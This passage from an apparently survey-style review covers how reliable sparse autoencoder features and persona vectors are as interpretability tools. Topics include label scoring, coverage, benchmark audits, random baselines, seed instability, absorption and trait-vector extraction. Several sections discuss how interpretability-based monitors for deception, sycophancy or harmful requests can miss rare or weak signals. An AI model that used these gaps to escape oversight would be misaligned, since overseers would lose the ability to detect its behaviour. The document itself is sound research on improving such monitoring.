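The top 16 passages may not be typical of the thousands that activate a feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, but weaker ones matched less well. For instance, one feature activated strongly on text about trains, ferries and tunnels, but also weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

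The label may be slightly wrong in such cases, or the SAE may have failed to separate two features. The model could also use weak activations to represent related ideas or low confidence. Templeton and colleagues were not too worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. That is less reassuring for monitoring, where a weak activation might be the only warning.

A simple remedy is to include examples that activate the feature more weakly. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) based each label on 40 examples, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs no label. A language model sees five passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers repeated the test at ten levels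 of activation strength to see whether the weaker examples still had something in common.

### Precision and coverage

Labeling a feature with a concept implies both that the feature is active only when the concept is present (precision) and that it is active whenever the concept is present (coverage). A "harmful requests" feature that is active on half of all harmful requests and on nothing else has perfect precision but only 50% coverage, so an alarm based on it would never go off by mistake but would miss half of all harmful requests.

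Tests such as detection reveal little about coverage, the share of passages fitting a label that activate the feature. Their positive examples all activate the feature, and their negative examples are often random passages. If a concept occurs in one passage in a thousand, 50 random passages have about a 5% chance of including it, so the test will rarely contain a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. A label that is too broad can also pass, because random passages seldom include the extra cases it covers.

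Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring coverage because it is hard to collect texts about a concept without bias. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

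The quality of the new passages doesn't seem to explain why some failed to activate a feature. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that failed as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

Only about 6% of these well-labelled features have low coverage, but the sample favors common and simple features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that often stayed inactive on shortened copies of their own examples. This left only about a fifth of the features they drew. The excluded features probably include those for rare dangers. Average coverage also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause of low coverage is absorption, which can keep a dog feature inactive on poodles.

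### How stable label scores are

A feature's score also depends on choices unrelated to the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label and the label's wording. For the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. In three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another no more than expected by chance. The fourth test, fuzzing, was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed.

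Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for programming should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text. Averages over many features were steadier, so the problem is worst for anyone who uses these scores to choose individual features for monitoring or steering.

The examples can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site cuts a 17-token window around each feature's strongest activation, so 91% of the active examples peak on the middle token. Chen found that a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked is right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of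 the time.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0%, no longer clearly ahead of the language models. A second rule, which only counts the marks, scored 96.9% and doesn't depend on where they fall in the inactive examples.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Still, a high fuzzing score on this data is weak evidence for a label. Chen suggests repeating each test with shuffled labels, so that the scoring model receives a different feature's label. In a simulation test on text windows without the position clue, one commercial model achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so those labels contained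 useful information.

### What a feature does to the output

The texts that activate a feature show when it responds, but not how it affects the model, so Templeton and colleagues changed features while the model ran. When they set the code error feature to three times its maximum on a program without bugs, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output of the correct program. When they set the addition feature high, the model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and said that the function returns the sum.

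These effects support the labels because the researchers had chosen the labels using only texts that activated the features. Paulo and colleagues developed a score based on this idea, which measures how well people or models can interpret the effects of changing a feature. With it, they found explanations for features that tests on activating text had missed.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a way to study features without any text. A model's unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a feature's direction by this matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For example, feature 2250 at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B makes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" more likely. Multiplying the feature's encoder weights by the embedding matrix shows which input tokens tend to activate it. A similar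 calculation with the next layer's attention weights shows whether the feature affects how information moves between tokens.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and embedding and it strongly favored a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met both criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens, and those in late layers mostly output tokens. To check that the matches mattered, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic features in each layer they tested. In 88–100% of cases, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than switching off a comparable non-semantic feature did.

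The figure of a quarter depends partly on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one reference layer would pass each criterion. Some features that pass may concern spelling more than meaning, such as one whose top tokens are mostly variants of "ex". A feature that fails could still be meaningful, because it might influence attention or represent an abstract concept, such as deception, that has no characteristic set of tokens.

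### What SAEBench measures

Researchers also need to compare whole dictionaries. The standard collection of tests for this is *SAEBench* (2025). Its main measures are:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How closely does the SAE rebuild activations, and how much do the model's predictions change if the reconstruction replaces them? |
| Sparse probing | Can a simple classifier recognize a concept, such as a text's language, from just a few features? |
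| Automated interpretability | Do automatic labels predict which texts activate the features? |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | If a probe for profession also relies on gender, does switching off the gender features remove the bias? |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Does switching off the features for one profession disrupt the probe for it but leave the probes for other professions intact? |
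| RAVEL | Can a few features change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language? |

The collection also includes tests for absorption and for removing knowledge from a model. A later addition, sae-probes, repeats sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier more carefully.

### Chanin's audit

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, put these measures through three tests. Chanin is also a co-author of *SAEBench*.

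The first test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Sae-probes scores varied by about 0.2% and label scores by 0.5%. The small variation in label scores is compatible with the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found, because the label score is an average over 1,000 features. TPP scores were much noisier. With 50 features switched off, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

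For the second test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from a known dictionary and checked whether the SAEs that better recovered the true directions also scored higher. Sparse probing mostly ranked them in the right order. At the standard setting of ten features switched off, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with recovery of the true directions. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten features switched off but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten switched off, a perfect SAE made from the true dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The test couldn't include label scores or RAVEL because artificial activations have no text.

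The third test tracked the scores of four quite different SAEs for Gemma 2 2B during training. Reconstruction, probing and label scores improved, but TPP and SCR got worse in all four SAEs when the tests switched off 50 or more features. At the standard setting, TPP improved, but SCR still got worse in two of the four.

Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested blocks each training step used, with three random starts for each. Of 34 scores, only seven clearly showed differences between the variants beyond chance: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live features, sae-probes with one and with five features, and one RAVEL score. Another twelve gave weak evidence of a difference. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable measure of SAE quality in the audit, but its results didn't always match those for reconstruction. The variant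 with one block did best on reconstruction, while the variant with two did best on sae-probes with five features.

Good sae-probes and label scores also don't show that a feature's decoder direction is right, which is what matters for steering. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each feature kept its encoder weights but received another feature's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the label score at 0.790, because both depend only on when features are active. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

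### Comparing SAE designs

These findings weaken many claims that one design beats another. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, for example, relies largely on higher detection and fuzzing scores. It uses one labelling method for every design, which removes some sources of error, but the result can still depend on the test. When van der Ben and colleagues held everything else fixed, they found a small-to-medium gap between Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation and almost none on fuzzing.

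Large differences between SAEs are easier to establish. Across Chanin's four very different SAEs, the measures gave broadly similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the close variants. Most new designs are small changes to existing ones, so a fair comparison needs several training runs per design and the same texts and labelling method throughout. It also needs more than one kind of measure, including at least one that tests the directions. Even if an SAE clearly outperformed another, that wouldn't show that it beats a random baseline or an ordinary probe.

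Chanin's comparison of close variants used one language model and only three runs per variant, so the count of seven useful scores could change. But a new design's small lead in a single training run may be due to the random seed.

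## Whether the features belong to the model or to the method

An SAE feature may be readable because the language model learned the concept, in which case the SAE reveals something about the model. But text itself is full of patterns, so an SAE may produce readable features from almost any numbers computed from text. To tell these cases apart, researchers have replaced parts of the language model or the SAE with random numbers and checked how much worse the results get. They have also trained SAEs repeatedly to see whether the same features reappear.

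### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of them. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the activations held no consistent information about the text.

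They drew 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. A flaw in the test probably doesn't explain the overlap, because if the scoring model could pass without reading the labels, as Chen found for Neuronpedia's data, the control should have scored well too.

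A random network can yield readable features because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an embedding is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum with the same coefficients z but new directions. An SAE trained on the result can recover z, but its features describe the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLP layers make their input look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

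The features differed in the range of tokens they responded to, which the label scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature for a single word is easy to label, so it can score as well as a feature for errors in code.

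Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as evidence that SAEs find something learned in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing learned. Individual features can provide better evidence. For example, the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to too many kinds of mistake for single tokens to explain it.

The share of features that reappear when the SAE is retrained also distinguishes trained models from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting weights on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialized copy. Many of the trained model's features reappeared in nearly every run. A far smaller share of the random copy's features did, although its features could still get high label scores.

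### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomized parts of the SAE. They tested three restricted designs:

- A frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- A frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
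- A soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and may adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token. Sparse probing here uses the single best feature for each concept, and chance is 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
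|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tests, even with only three runs of each design.

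The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each unit vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a perpendicular part of length up to 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point that part at a real concept, giving the feature a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum perpendicular part to 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell to 0.681, which is still surprisingly high.

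The frozen decoder's probing score isn't surprising, since probing depends only on when features are active, and the encoder could still learn that. The frozen encoder's score is more informative because random projections determine when its features are active, yet the best of them scored 0.14 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. A single feature that detects a concept fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

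They also tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

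This test is more crowded than the real case, with a fifth as many active features as dimensions, compared with 7% in the Gemma SAEs. But the problem was not impossible, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common. BatchTopK, with the same data and 67% of the variance explained, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

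### The same data with a different seed

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights. If SAEs discover the units a model uses, changing the seed should barely change the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs from different seeds, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations from Pythia 160M in the same order. They paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

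Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same Pythia activations, changing only the random seed, and found that only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short strings inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who finds no feature for a concept in one SAE can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, because another seed might have produced such a feature.

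The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same difference on GPT-2, but stability came at a price:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% |
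|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 64 active features, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

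The features that rarely reappeared mattered less to the model's predictions. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still had a much larger effect. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. The smaller effect of unstable features is reassuring about the SAE's overall picture of the model, but less so for monitoring, because a feature for a rare danger would also have little effect on average predictions.

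Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend the unstable features by arguing that two SAEs can represent the same region of activation space with entirely different features. Suppose some activations vary within a plane and point in all directions equally often. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both represent the activations equally well, but the closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no features match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

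The unstable features in GPT-2 seem to follow this pattern. The space spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for those of other runs almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 features and placed 20 of them in a shared plane. SAEs reliably found the other 80, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large: its effective size is around 60% of the available dimensions. Knowing that a concept lies somewhere in it doesn't give us a direction to monitor or steer along.

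Longer training doesn't remove the problem, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Combining runs helped more. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance, although it required several training runs.

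The amount of training data affects which features an SAE learns more than how well it reconstructs activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's definition, the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations shared only 2.2% of its features with the reference, and the one trained on 50 million shared 28.9%.

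Ghosh and colleagues also report a weaker kind of agreement, in which a feature's encoder and decoder match it to the same partner in the other dictionary, even if the similarity is low. This held for 67% of features at 5 million activations. Some of this agreement may come from the starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same seed. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed, so similar features in neighboring layers may partly reflect their shared start.

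### Splitting and absorption

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split a feature into narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. This does little harm if the larger dictionary also keeps the general feature. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in the general feature, as when the dog feature stays off on poodles.

The standard example, as Paulo and Belrose summarize it, comes from *A is for Absorption* by Chanin and colleagues. An SAE may have one feature for tokens that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the feature for L can stay off.

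Training an SAE for sparsity encourages it to combine directions that occur together into one feature. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular unit directions, one for the initial L and one for the animal. An SAE that keeps them separate needs two active features. If the lion feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone, at a strength of 1.41. The SAE can then use the other active feature to represent something else.

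Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured a case with the letter A. They trained SAEs of different sizes on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The table shows how often each feature was active on inputs with four two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
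| 512 | Any "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | Any "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the larger dictionary, the general feature did not activate on about three quarters of the "ab" inputs. The "ab" feature's direction contained a substantial part of the general "a" direction, as in the lion example.

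Peng and colleagues see this splitting as a passing stage, since the general feature became active on most of its cases again at still larger sizes. Their largest SAEs also allowed 128 active features per text, compared with 32 in the SAE with 2,048 features. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same limit of 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from setting this limit too low.

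Loosening the limit on active features may make features less reproducible, though. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising the limit from 32 to 80 in a TopK SAE increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%. Nobody has shown that one setting avoids both problems in a large chat model.

### Whether there is one right dictionary

The early hope for SAEs was that they would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of basic features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there, but others improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. Leask then tested whether the features are basic by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE often broke them down into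 combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, which suggests that the features of large SAEs aren't basic.

Peng and colleagues argue that basic features exist. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sparse sum of directions from one fixed dictionary. They prove that if the features also occur in every possible combination, no other dictionary can use fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many on some inputs. Real activations almost certainly don't meet these conditions exactly, so they also study SAEs that are too small and only approximate the activations. In theory, such SAEs should find the most common basic features first and add rarer ones as they grow.

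In dictionaries of 4,096 features for two embedding models, about 70% of the directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

These results are good evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but they come from embedding models, which don't generate text. They also mostly concern common features. A guarantee that an SAE finds common features first agrees with the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it helps little with rare, dangerous concepts.

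Peng and colleagues also decompose features in the opposite direction from Leask, who breaks large-dictionary features into small-dictionary ones. One feature in their 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They expressed it as a combination of features from the largest dictionary, which separate these meanings. Because decomposition works in both directions, writing one feature as a sum of others doesn't show which are more basic. Deciding that requires another criterion, such as which set describes the data with the fewest active features, or which set the model's later layers respond to.

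The criterion of fewest features depends in turn on how researchers scale the activations. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, stretched artificial data by up to 100 times more in some directions than in others. This loses no information, but an error along the most stretched direction then counts 10,000 times as much in the squared loss. The average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones fell from 0.84 with the original scaling to 0.50 with the stretched data. Nobody knows which scaling is right for a real model.

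Leask concludes that SAEs may still be useful and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. How much uniqueness matters also depends on the task. A sycophancy alarm needs a feature that is active on sycophantic answers, and researchers can check this on new answers even if another seed would not produce the same feature. To claim that a model has no hidden feature for deception, researchers would need a complete dictionary, but each new seed or larger dictionary may add features that the last one lacked.

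## How a persona vector is extracted

Unlike SAE features, persona vectors start from a trait researchers choose in advance. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method for computing them in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025) and applied it to evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* reports that they tested it on open models such as Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and that Anthropic claims a clear definition of a trait is enough to get a vector for it. Later studies suggest this is often but not always true.

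### From a description to a direction

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the method to compute a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They described the trait in a sentence: altruistic answers favor other people, often at the speaker's own expense, and ask for nothing back.
2. They prepared five instructions that encourage altruism and five that discourage it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 questions, all moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers.
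3. Qwen answered every question after every instruction, which gave 500 answers.
4. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the altruism of each answer from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the encouraged one scored at least 50 and the discouraged one scored less.
5. They ran the remaining answers through Qwen and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, separately for each layer.
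6. At each layer, they subtracted the average for the discouraged answers from the average for the encouraged ones.
7. They chose layer 20 of 28, where the vector had stable effects.

The filter in step 4 is necessary because a model doesn't always follow the instruction. Many researchers also have the judge score coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, keeps only answers that score at least 50 for both trait and coherence. The procedure is easy to automate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, with 2,400 encouraged and 2,400 discouraged answers for each, or more than a million in total.

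The subtraction in step 6 is a difference of means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ a₊ − (1/n₋) Σ a₋

Each a₊ is the average activation over one answer that shows the trait, and n₊ is the number of such answers. The symbols a₋ and n₋ are the same quantities for the answers that don't show it.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers. If activations average (2, 1, 0) over answers that show the trait and (0.5, 1, 0.5) over answers that don't, the persona vector is the difference, (1.5, 0, −0.5). Its second number is 0 because both averages have the same second number. The vector's length is √2.5, or about 1.58, and dividing by it gives the unit vector (0.95, 0, −0.32). A new activation of (1, 2, 0) has a projection of 0.95 on this unit vector.

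That number is hard to interpret without the projections of the two averages, which are 1.90 for the trait answers and 0.32 for the non-trait answers. The new activation therefore lies 40% of the way from the non-trait average to the trait average.

The formula gives a different vector at each layer. To choose one, researchers usually steer the model with several of them and pick the one that raises the judge's trait scores most. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in two open models. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. A full search took roughly 3 to 13 hours per trait on one GPU, which reusing a layer that worked elsewhere would avoid. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) scaled its layers for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those it chose for a 7-billion-parameter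 one, and acknowledges that they may not be the best.

### Earlier versions of the subtraction

Persona vector extraction builds on two older methods. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, the simple form of steering described earlier, in 2023. Rimsky and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of prompts. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) describes how it works. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behavior, such as "(A)", and the other with the answer that doesn't. Researchers take the difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter. They assign the letters at random so that any difference between the letters A and B averages out.

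The two prompts in such a pair differ by a single letter. Persona vectors are extracted from free-form answers of many words, which are closer to how a chatbot behaves in practice. But unrelated differences between these answers, such as length and tone, are more likely to affect the vector.

### When the answers differ in more than the trait

In the three-number example, suppose the second number measures formality and the trait answers are also more formal, averaging 2.5 on that number instead of 1. The vector becomes (1.5, 1.5, −0.5). A formal answer that shows none of the trait, with an activation of (0.5, 2.5, 0.5), then projects 47% of the way from the non-trait average to the trait average, only because it is formal.

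Such mixtures are easy to create by accident. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a formality vector from prompts such as requests for a professional email about quarterly performance and a text to a friend about the same quarter. The two requests differ in genre and audience as well as formality.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* how much the contrasting texts matter. They compared nine ways to compute a direction for risk-taking in four open models, measuring how the models described themselves in questionnaires and how much risk they took in two gambling tasks from psychology, one with cards and one with balloons. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effect of random directions.

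Five of the methods started from descriptions of a person's character, and one of these followed the persona vector recipe. Directions from these five methods changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed how the models gambled in none of 40. Directions computed from a model's own choices in a task changed its gambling in all 16 tests and had little effect on how it described itself. Only 7% of their effect carried over to the other task.

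Directions computed from task instructions, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible, changed both. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that these directions partly represented large quantities. When they removed the components that matched such surface cues, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained.

Descriptions of a trait do sometimes change behavior, however. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector raised the amount that Qwen gave to another player from an average of $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Their questions were dilemmas that called for a decision, which may have made the vector more relevant to the model's choices than a description of a risk-loving person would.

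A comparison can avoid differences in wording by using the same answer under both instructions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral instruction. The model then read each answer twice, first after an instruction that framed the speaker as dangerously reckless, and again after an instruction that framed the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in its activations came from what the model had been told about the speaker.

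Nadaf computed a small set of directions for this contrast and similar sets for contrasts in style and topic. The persona directions overlapped with the style directions at 0.182 and with the topic directions at 0.097, where 1 is complete overlap and random directions would overlap at about 0.002. Most of the persona structure was therefore separate from style, but some overlap remained even with identical wording. These results come from one model. The method shows how the model represents a speaker described to it, which may differ from how it behaves when playing that character.

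Vectors for different traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly similar directions, probably because texts about anxious people often mention poor attention. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues computed vectors for eight reasoning roles, such as planner and verifier, in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026). By their measure, the eight vectors amounted to only 1.9 to 3.7 independent directions, depending on the model. Projections onto these vectors predicted whether the model's answer was correct, but projections onto random directions did so about as well, so a useful prediction doesn't show that a vector's label is right.

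Successful steering doesn't prove that a trait has a single direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) computed three vectors for evil in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two vectors was below 0.5. Yet each vector made the model's text more evil in all three formats, although one of the nine increases was small enough to be due to chance. There may be no single "evil direction" for the method to find, only a range of directions with similar effects.

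### What depends on the judge

The judge determines which answers go into the averages. To test how much the choice of judge matters, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and recomputed the vectors for four traits. The two versions of each vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, so switching judges barely changed the direction.

It made more difference to how strong the vectors appeared. The table shows how much each vector for evil raised the average evil score, with each judge scoring text from the vectors it had helped to select:

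| Texts used for the vector | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Character descriptions | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Dialogues | 9.9 | 19.2 |
| Short stories | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| All three | 12.4 | 17.3 |

The dialogue vector was the weakest according to one judge and the strongest according to the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively the same, but although every vector works according to both judges, the rankings differ. They also checked GPT-4.1-mini against two people, who agreed with it about 91% of the time. This was an easy test, because each comparison paired an answer that GPT-4.1-mini had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70.

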